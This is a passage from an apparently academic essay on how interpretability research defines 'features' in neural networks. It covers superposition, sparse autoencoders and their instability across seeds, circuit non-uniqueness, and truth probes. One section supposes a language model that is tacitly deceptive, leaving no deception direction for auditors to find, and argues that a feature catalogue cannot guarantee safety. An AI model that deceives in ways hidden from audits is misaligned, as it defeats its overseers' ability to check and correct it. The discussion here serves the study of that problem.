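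An older definition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere slightly, which would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. This interference should disappear in a network with enough neurons, so the paper suggested defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The definition depends on the network's use of a feature only indirectly, through what training would produce in the larger network. It is hard to apply because nobody has trained that larger network. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* estimates that large models already have hundreds of millions of features or more, and a network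 with a neuron for each might also have room for neurons that respond to single training examples.

Many researchers define a feature as a direction, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that the direction must correspond to an interpretable concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit Park and colleagues with the formal version, which defines a feature as a direction $v$ such that $v \cdot a$ varies systematically with some property, where $a$ is the activation. This definition concerns what can be read from the activation and doesn't require the network to use the direction.

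The linear representation hypothesis turns the definition into a claim about networks. In its weak form, Barez and colleagues explain, some concepts have such directions. In its strong form all concepts are best represented this way, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions $\phi_i$:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Joshi and colleagues define a feature only as a subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. They leave it to further experiments to establish whether a feature means anything. The definition doesn't refer to use, and it gives every network infinitely many features, nearly all of them of no interest. This does no harm as long as researchers don't present finding a feature as a discovery.

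The usage that researchers describe as dominant today ties features to sparse autoencoders. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), for example, uses "feature" for a latent and treats its relation to human concepts as an open question. This is an operational definition in Bridgman's sense, because the training procedure determines what counts as a feature. A latent can count as a feature even if the original network uses nothing like it.

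Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature associated with a concept is a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to its presence or expression. The causal condition requires that editing the structure changes the network's behaviour. The definition also depends on the researcher, because Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any representation of a human-interpretable concept. They allow that a network may have concepts no human can describe, but taken literally, their usage leaves those concepts without features.

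The three-number network, whose later layers read only the first number, shows how much the choice matters. Here is which directions qualify as features, with the last three rows asking for a feature of truth:

| A feature is ... | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any subspace | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a direction that varies with the property | yes | yes | yes | no |
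| a structure both predictive and causally relevant | yes | yes | no | no |
| a variable that the later layers compute with | yes | no | no | no |

The direction $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ passes the causal test only because it overlaps with the first number. Two researchers could agree on every fact about this network and still report different numbers of truth features.

### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component of a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind have long had terms that clear up this part of the confusion. They call the component that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The word "dog", for example, is a vehicle whose content is the animal.

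Engels and colleagues have both in one equation. Their version of the superposition hypothesis is that an activation is a sum

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t),$$

where $t$ is the input text. Each function $f_i$ gives the value of some property of the text, so it belongs on the side of content. The matrix $V_i$ places that value in activation space, and its columns are directions inside the network. Someone who says that features are in the input is talking about $f_i$, and someone who says that they are in the network is talking about $V_i$. There is nothing left for them to argue about.

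Other disagreements are also partly verbal. If two networks represent French with different directions, they have the same feature in the sense of content, but different features in the sense of vehicle. The dispute over whether some features are nonlinear also depends partly on what the word means. A circle is not a line, but it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues explain that the features they found are linear in that they occupy a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

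Distinguishing a vehicle from its content doesn't settle what gives the vehicle that content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes something represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might lie in the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, the examples that shaped it in training, or its relations to other vehicles. Researchers who disagree over whether a direction in LLaMA-2 represents truth or common belief already agree on the vehicle, so separating it from the content won't resolve their disagreement.

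It also doesn't settle whether a given structure is a vehicle. On the definition that Williams and colleagues use, a representation has the function of carrying information and thereby driving appropriate behaviour, so the network must use it. A subspace or a latent is only a candidate until someone shows that it has that function, so a researcher who translates "feature" as "vehicle" implicitly makes a causal claim.

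### A network that adds

The primitive sense should be easiest to apply to a small network trained on a task with a known answer. Nanda and colleagues trained one on modular addition, where the network must output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. Counting days of the week is the same task with $p = 7$, since five days after Saturday is Thursday. The network represents each input as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos \omega a$ and $\sin \omega a$ for the input $a$, where $\omega$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/p$. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that behaves like $\cos \omega(a + b - c)$, which is highest at the correct remainder.

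To get from the two circles to that score, the network needs something like the identity

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b.$$

In the original account, the MLP multiplies the cosines and sines together. Researchers checked this against every possible input and it held up. But the MLP has no operation for multiplying two inputs. Its neurons form weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, so the account did not explain how the multiplication happens.

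One of the researchers later proposed that it relies on squares, because $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$ and a few straight segments can approximate a square. That turned out to be wrong. Further analysis showed the MLP approximating an integral. In a simplified version, each neuron has its own angle $\varphi$, adds $\cos(\omega a + \varphi)$ to $\cos(\omega b + \varphi)$, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and contributes to the score of $c$ with weight $\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)$. With many neurons at evenly spread angles, the total approaches

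$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\big(0,\ \cos(\omega a + \varphi) + \cos(\omega b + \varphi)\big)\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\big|\cos \tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\big| \cos \omega(a+b-c).$$

The factor in front is the same for every $c$, so the right answer still scores highest. No neuron computes a square or a product of cosines.

The accounts in terms of squares and integrals are rivals, because they describe the same neurons differently and only one fits. Multiplication and the integral are compatible, because "the MLP multiplies" is a reasonable coarse description of a step and the integral explains how that step works. Williams and colleagues compare such cases to biology, where a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and has a mechanism of ion channels at the level below, and neither level is the real one. If they are right, "the primitives of the algorithm"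 refers to particular variables only once someone specifies a level.

This barely affects the other definitions. The product $\cos \omega a \cos \omega b$ is a function of the input, so it remains a feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, whatever the MLP does. Every revision also kept the circles that represent $a$ and $b$, and changed only the claim about how the network computes with them. That claim changed even though the network is small enough for researchers to test on all its inputs, so a claim to have found the primitives of a large language model should be treated as much less certain.

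### Days of the week

Nanda and colleagues found circles in a network that only did addition. Engels and colleagues looked for similar structures in ordinary language models, and first needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent or form a mixture. Independence means that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as might be true of latitude and longitude. In a mixture, some cases fall entirely in a lower-dimensional space and the rest fall outside it. Their example is dog breed, where each breed has its own axis.

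Points spread around a circle meet neither condition. A point's horizontal position limits its height to at most two values, so the two coordinates aren't independent, however you rotate the circle.

They searched for such features by grouping sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions. A circle tends to produce many latents, because learning a separate latent for each part of the circle incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two at once. They sorted the latents of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, into 1,000 groups and ranked the groups by how irreducible they looked. The groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the points lay around a circle in calendar order. If a feature is the same thing as a latent, then the days of the week are a whole family of features.

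They then tested whether models use the circle by giving them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8, about as many as it would get by guessing. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the activation at the weekday's name to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

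This is good evidence that later layers use the plane of the circle to identify which day the prompt mentions, but weaker evidence that the models add by moving around the circle, as the name "circular feature" suggests. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle to do the computation.

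Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle of days and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day in a sentence such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the model's predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push.

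As a prompt became more evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed lined up with one day or the other, which suggests that the gaps don't represent uncertainty between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they steered around the circle from an early layer, the model's output also changed in jumps, with little movement near each day. They are cautious about this last result because the model's scores for the weekday names account for much of the pattern, and nobody knows how reliably such flat stretches indicate real states. Weekdays are also separate to begin with, so a concept like colour could turn out differently.

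If they are right, the strict definition of irreducibility has an awkward result. A straight line passes through any two of the seven exact points, so two-sevenths of the cases would lie on a line and the rest off it. The weekday feature would then count as a mixture, and so as reducible. Engels and colleagues had already replaced the strict test with a matter of degree, and they list as a limitation that their definitions are purely statistical and involve no interventions. A definition that requires causal relevance does better here, because it lets a researcher say that the seven positions belong to the feature and the arcs between them do not, a distinction she could not draw from the shape alone.

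### A memorised fact

A language model can output some facts that don't follow from any rule, such as a celebrity's date of birth, which the network must have memorised.

The date is not a property of the input, because the question "When was she born?" doesn't contain the answer. Under the input-property definition, there could at most be a feature for the celebrity being mentioned. Williams and colleagues report a related complaint from the philosopher David Chalmers, that talk of "features" blurs different kinds of content. A network could represent an object, a property, or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

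Definitions of features in terms of activation space have a different problem. Researchers think that MLPs play a large part in retrieving facts, which would put a fact such as a celebrity's birthday in the network's weights. There may be no direction, subspace or active latent that corresponds to the birthday until someone asks about the celebrity, and then there may be one only briefly. If features are structures in activations, then a model's memorised knowledge is mostly not made of features, and a complete list of what is active on ordinary text could miss much of it.

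The primitive sense works better here, because looking something up can be a step in an algorithm. But it doesn't settle how much of a network's behaviour to describe as lookup. A table with 49 entries would reproduce a model's answers to the 49 weekday prompts, and a list with one entry per input describes any network perfectly on the inputs it covers. Such a list may be the right description for birthdays, since there is nothing more compact to find, but for addition it would miss the rule and fail on the first input outside the list. A researcher therefore can't identify the primitives just from a perfect match between a description and a network's behaviour. She also has to know how the network arrived at its answers, or at least how it behaves on new inputs.

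### The strong feature hypothesis

All of these definitions allow that a network might do some of its computation without features, but some research programmes need a stronger claim. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that every direction in the sum has a single meaning that a person could understand in isolation. If both are true, a long enough catalogue of labelled directions describes the whole network, and a safety team could in principle search it for anything dangerous.

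Barez and colleagues cite Smith (2024) for the opposing view, that some features may be only by-products of how circuits operate. Smith does not deny that many concepts have directions, but points out that finding more of them would not show that everything in the network works the same way, because researchers find the cases that suit their tools.

The assumption that each feature has a single meaning is also less clear than it looks. It is hard to say, for example, whether a network ought to have a direction for "dog" or for the narrower concept "greyhound". A variable like the counter mentioned earlier could have its own direction and still make no sense to someone who looks only at the texts on which it is active, because its meaning depends on the program around it.

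The deepest objection is that some knowledge isn't stored as a separate representation. A chess player who never moves a knight illegally might consult an internal statement of the rule, but if applying a statement always required consulting another one, the process would never end. At some point the player must simply be disposed to act as the rule requires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. Similarly, a chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may rank one move above another because of everything its search found, without storing the reason anywhere. A language model might also be tacitly deceptive, if its tendency to mislead people came from many small mechanisms and there was no deception direction for an auditor to find.

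Defenders of features can answer some of these objections by broadening the definition. They can stop requiring features to be lines, as Engels and colleagues do, and include planes and circles. They can also stop requiring that people understand every feature. The definition of a concept in Barez and colleagues' survey already covers reusable units of information that humans have no words for, and a counter could be one of those. Neither change helps with tacit knowledge, which has no vehicle for a broader definition to include.

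The chess program is a weaker example than it seems, because its search is a separate procedure that calls a neural network many times, and nobody has shown that a language model does anything comparable when it computes one token. A defender could therefore accept that whole systems have tacit knowledge and still expect a single pass through a network to consist of explicit features. The regress argument shows that explicit features must end at some level, but it doesn't show which. That level has to be found empirically, and it could be different for grammar and for deception.

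Another reply is that hardly anyone believes the strong hypothesis. Smith partly concedes this, though people can rely on an assumption that they would reject if someone stated it to them. A plan to make a model safe by checking every feature relies on the strong hypothesis, but most other uses of features don't. Finding a direction that is active when a model lies is useful even if the model also has ways of lying that involve no such direction. Features can also be useful without being primitives. If a model behaves alike on all the inputs in a group, engineers can test the group with a few examples, even if the group doesn't match a distinction in the model's algorithm.

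The objection therefore shows that the catalogue cannot serve as a guarantee, but it does not rule out searching for particular features. It also affects how far researchers can define a feature without mentioning how the network uses it. A researcher can at least begin to define "French" or "Monday" from the texts on which a direction is active, but she can begin to define a counter only from what the rest of the network does with it.

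## Whether a network determines one correct set of features

Researchers who define "feature" differently will list different features for the same network. Suppose they agree on a definition and take features to be the directions whose weighted sum makes up an activation. The three-number network gave a reason to doubt that even this would produce a single list, because infinitely many directions satisfied the same three clauses. Researchers have since looked for the same problem in trained networks, and their results support a general argument:

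1. If a network alone determined its features, good methods for finding features would agree about them, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the list.
2. The methods that researchers use do not agree.
3. So either these methods are not good ones, or the researcher's choices help to determine what counts as a feature.

Someone who blames the methods will look for better ones. Someone who thinks the researcher's choices matter will stop expecting the methods to converge.

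### Colours and shapes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can work exactly as intended and still produce a list of features that doesn't match how the network computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. In a smaller version that is easy to check by hand, a network processes red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs equally often, and its activations have only two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A later layer uses only the first number and outputs "stop" when it is positive.

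One possible dictionary has a latent for each property: red is $(1, 0)$, blue is $(-1, 0)$, cube is $(0, 1)$ and egg is $(0, -1)$. Another has a latent for each kind of object, so that a red cube has its own direction, $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1)$. Both dictionaries have four latents, and both rebuild every activation perfectly. For a red cube,

$$(1,1) \;=\; 1\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,1) \;=\; \sqrt2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1).$$

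The usual sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents' values. This sum is 2 when the dictionary has separate latents for the properties and $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, when it has one latent for the whole object. Training therefore favours the dictionary of whole objects, even though the network uses colour on its own. The comparison assumes that every direction has length one. Designers impose this rule because training could otherwise shrink the penalty almost to nothing by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

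A different set of inputs can reverse the result without changing the network. Suppose some inputs have a colour but no particular shape, or a shape but no particular colour. A blue input with no particular shape has the activation $(-1, 0)$, and the object dictionary can rebuild it only by combining "blue cube" with "blue egg".

| Input | Properties: sum of values | Objects: sum of values | Properties: latents active | Objects: latents active |
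|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| blue, no particular shape | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |

If a fraction $q$ of the inputs have only one property, the average penalty is $2 - q$ with property latents and 1.41 with object latents, so property latents have the lower penalty when $q$ is above 0.59. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. The average number is $2 - q$ with property latents and $1 + q$ with object latents, so property latents are sparser by this measure when $q$ is above 0.5. When $q$ is 0.55, which dictionary is sparser depends on the measure, even though the network and inputs are the same.

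### What reconstruction leaves open

Without any sparsity penalty, the choice would be far wider. An SAE rebuilds an activation as $b + Dz$, where $z$ lists the latents' values and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Take any matrix $M$ that has an inverse, and let

$$z' = Mz, \qquad D' = DM^{-1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad D'z' = DM^{-1}Mz = Dz.$$

A researcher could replace the features "red" and "cube" in a dictionary with their sum and their difference, and adjust the directions to compensate. The new dictionary would rebuild every activation exactly as the old one did, so she could not use reconstruction error to determine which pair was right.

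The sparsity penalty rules out most of these mixtures because they make too many latents active at once. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) states that the exact symmetries of an SAE are reorderings and positive rescalings of its latents, and that fixing the directions at length one removes the rescalings. Reordering is a trivial difference that the argument's first premise allows. But some mixing of latents that are often active together can still leave the SAE's loss nearly unchanged.

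Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence singles out one value for it. Joshi and colleagues use a weaker notion that suits interpretability better. They put hypotheses in the same equivalence class if a researcher cannot tell them apart with the methods she has, so the classes depend on what she can do. In the paper's example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but a researcher with a magnet can tell them apart. A quantity is identifiable up to these classes if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values for different classes.

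One reply to the argument is that a network could determine its features up to some equivalence class larger than reordering, and methods that disagreed about individual latents might still agree about the class. Joshi and colleagues also point to proofs that no method can recover the variables underlying some data from the data alone, without further assumptions. A researcher who wants a smaller class therefore has to add assumptions or data. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts up to order and scale, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. In the example of the coloured shapes, a researcher who supplied pairs that differ only in colour would recover colour, partly because she had decided to vary it.

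### Changing the seed

Real SAEs also learn different features when only their random starting weights differ. These weights are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same layer of the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the pairing of latents between two SAEs with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They made one pairing with the encoders' directions and another with the decoders'. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold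 is fairly generous, since it allows partners to be about 45 degrees apart.

Only 30 per cent of the 131,000 latents in an SAE trained on Llama 3 8B were shared. The figure was 42 per cent for an SAE with about 32,800 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

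Unmatched latents were on average harder to interpret than shared ones, but some had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A list of the network's features based on one training run could therefore include a feature for those citations that would be missing from a list based on another seed.

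These numbers depend on the design of the SAE. Most of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of latent values agreed more, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared between seeds. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Someone who believes there is a single correct list can reasonably argue that large TopK dictionaries are just poor tools for finding it.

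But SAEs of the same design can agree for reasons unrelated to the network's computation. In the example of the coloured shapes, the penalty on the sum of values would favour whole objects with every seed. Other researchers had found that latents matched well between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the SAEs' makers that all of them had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match.

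One response is to train SAEs for consistency. Paulo and Belrose report that two TopK SAEs with different seeds improved when researchers forced them to align during training. This makes the list of features more repeatable, and so more convenient to share, but it can't show that the list is correct, because two SAEs could be trained to agree on whole objects as easily as on properties. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that finding the same latent across runs doesn't validate the meaning someone has given it.

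A better reply is that SAEs trained from different seeds can share a subspace even when their individual latents differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs from 96 seeds. The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they lay mostly in a relatively low-dimensional subspace, and each seed's subspace closely approximated the others. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the seed mainly affects how an SAE mixes directions within a shared subspace. Similarly, the dictionaries of properties and of whole objects use different directions in the same plane.

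This is good evidence that the network determines more than comparing single latents suggests. If features are subspaces, as Joshi and colleagues define them, much of the disagreement between seeds may disappear. But knowing the plane doesn't tell us whether the network uses colour and shape separately or uses whole objects, which many researchers want to know. The result is also less informative the larger the shared subspace is, because a large enough subspace would include nearly everything and so would match across seeds however little the SAEs had in common.

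### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also choose how many latents an SAE has. For three colours and three shapes, an SAE needs six latents for the properties or nine for the combinations. Six latents are too few to represent every combination separately, so the choice of size can affect whether researchers find properties or combinations.

Some researchers hoped to find the true features by training larger dictionaries. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested whether SAEs find such a set, mainly on GPT-2, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

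To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information that it had missed. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already covered the same information, which was then added twice. They could swap these in for the corresponding latents in the smaller SAE. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both a latent for "blue" and one for "square".

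They then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. When they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to choose the right latent from five, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

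So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and many latents in the larger ones are not atomic. This doesn't show that the network itself computes with those parts. Any direction can be written as a sum of others, and the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The network might represent Einstein as a unit, with a direction that lies near "science" and "German" because these concepts are often relevant together. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task.

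Researchers who would rather not choose by task could look for the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activations. The description has to include the dictionary itself as well as the active latents, so that adding latents is no longer free. Suppose that all nine coloured shapes are equally common, and measure length in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. (The latents' values are constant here, so they add nothing.) A code that exploits the fact that each object has one colour and one shape needs

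$$\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 = \log_2 9 \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

to specify an object by its properties. Naming one of nine whole objects takes exactly as many. The property dictionary then wins, because it has to list only six directions instead of nine.

A simpler code might use only the fact that two of the six latents are active. There are 15 such pairs, so specifying one takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits. With enough data, the extra 0.74 bits per object add up to more than the bits needed to describe three additional directions, so the dictionary of whole objects gives the shorter total description. Description length is a more principled criterion than the sum of the latents' values, because it includes the size of the dictionary and can favour a dictionary that captures structure such as the division into colours and shapes. But the result can still depend on which code the researcher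 chooses.

### Data with known features, and networks with none

If SAEs disagree because the methods are poor, they should also fail on data whose true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* using artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so that the settings matched the data.

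When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds captured about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic test, where some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other kinds between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

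There was a single correct list in these tests, and most of the methods missed it. Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that no correct list exists. Agreement between SAEs may also be a poor guide to whether they are correct, since TopK succeeded here but was the design that depended more on the seed in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The two studies used very different data, so this comparison is only suggestive. TopK's success may also depend on the right settings. In a different test with 128 artificial features, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features with 20 latents active and 23.4 per cent with 50. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. The experimenters also built these activations as sums of separate features, and a language model's activations may not have that structure.

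Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3. In one restricted version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they trained the directions too, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. If the standard quality tests detect real features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher.

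The version with limited movement came close to the ordinary SAEs on nearly every measure. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs. To test editing, the researchers changed latents so that a model would place Paris in Japan while still treating its inhabitants as French speakers. The limited version scored 0.73 on editing and the ordinary SAE scored 0.72. SAEs with completely fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

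Training can still change the directions substantially in the limited version. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a target can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The close results show that two dictionaries with quite different directions can earn almost the same scores, but not that random directions are as good as learned ones. The completely fixed version was clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

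Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. A language model then wrote a description of each latent, and they scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. For the larger models, the scores were similar whether or not the weights were random. The scores fell nearly to chance only when the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced every token's input with fresh noise each time the token occurred.

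A likely explanation is that text has a sparse structure, since any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network preserves much of that structure. If so, the latents may correctly describe something in the activations that the network never learned. Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to one or a few. An easily described latent is therefore poor evidence of something the network has learned, though more specific tests can still distinguish trained networks from random ones.

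### Many circuits for one behaviour

Nobody can try every possible dictionary for a language model, so someone who believes there is one correct set of features can always hope that a better search would find it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

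Several algorithms compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either condition holds. The two algorithms have different intermediate results, so someone who wants to know the features of a network that computes XOR will want to know which algorithm it uses.

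Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron in a way that fitted its activations. On average, about 536 different assignments fitted each circuit.

They also started from the two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a candidate, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Although this causal test is demanding, 159 assignments of intermediate results to neurons passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

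In repeats of the experiment with other networks, larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. The search was so thorough that a better one wouldn't help. To get one answer, researchers have to use stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network, including those in parts it would otherwise leave out.

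With only four possible inputs, however, many different descriptions will fit by coincidence. The number of explanations fell when the network was trained to compute several gates at once, though only up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, which might rule out most of the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. As a first check, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

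Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more hopeful about algorithms. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although different components carried it out. They suggest that researchers treat their level of description as a hypothesis and try another level if the first proves unstable. This advice is sensible, but finding the same algorithm repeatedly doesn't show that no other algorithm would fit as well. To show that, researchers have to search for alternatives, as Méloux and colleagues did.

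The problem becomes extreme if researchers can translate between networks and algorithms in any way they like. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that sufficiently powerful nonlinear translations can align a network with almost any algorithm. The XOR network illustrates part of the reason. If its four inputs produce four different activations at some layer, an unrestricted translation can be a four-row table that labels each activation with whatever intermediate result an algorithm requires. The algorithm's structure then comes entirely from the table. This resembles Newman's objection that any large enough collection can be given any structure.

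One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones, which are much less permissive. Researchers who developed a method for finding linear alignments report that the structure it finds in random networks does not carry over to new cases. But restricting translations to linear ones assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which an interpretability researcher might want to test. If a network stored the day of the week only in a complicated nonlinear way, the restriction would lead her to conclude that it had no such variable. The restriction is reasonable if the network's later layers can read only simple patterns, which she can investigate.

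### Looking at what later layers do

Most of the methods that disagree so badly look for features in a layer's activations without using what the network does next. This leaves out information, as the network with coloured shapes shows. Its later layer outputs "stop" for anything red. Describing that layer takes one rule with property latents (stop if "red" is active) but two with object latents (one for red cubes and one for red eggs). If a description has to cover the later layer as well as the activations, the property dictionary gains an advantage that doesn't depend on how often the different objects occur.

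The result would be different if the later layer output "stop" only for red cubes and blue eggs. Two simple rules would then be enough with object latents, but with property latents every rule would have to combine a colour with a shape. The activations are identical in both networks, so no method that uses only activations could show that the networks need different dictionaries.

Examining the rest of the network can therefore settle some questions that the activations leave open, but only if we count the network's own use of a structure as part of what makes it a feature. Even then, there might not be one correct dictionary. If a network had both kinds of later layer, a dictionary of properties would give the simplest account of one layer, and a dictionary of objects would give the simplest account of the other. A researcher could keep both dictionaries or look for a compromise that makes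 the whole description as short as possible. She would also have to choose a measure of simplicity, and the example with nine coloured shapes showed that two reasonable measures can give different results.

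## What a probe shows about a network

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on one layer's activations for true and false statements, and it labels 96 per cent of new statements correctly. She now has an instrument, and she has learned that a linear classifier can tell these true statements from these false ones by their activations at that layer. Researchers call this decodability. If she says the probe detects "truth" or "what the model believes", she is naming a construct, and the 96 per cent accuracy does not establish that the probe detects it.

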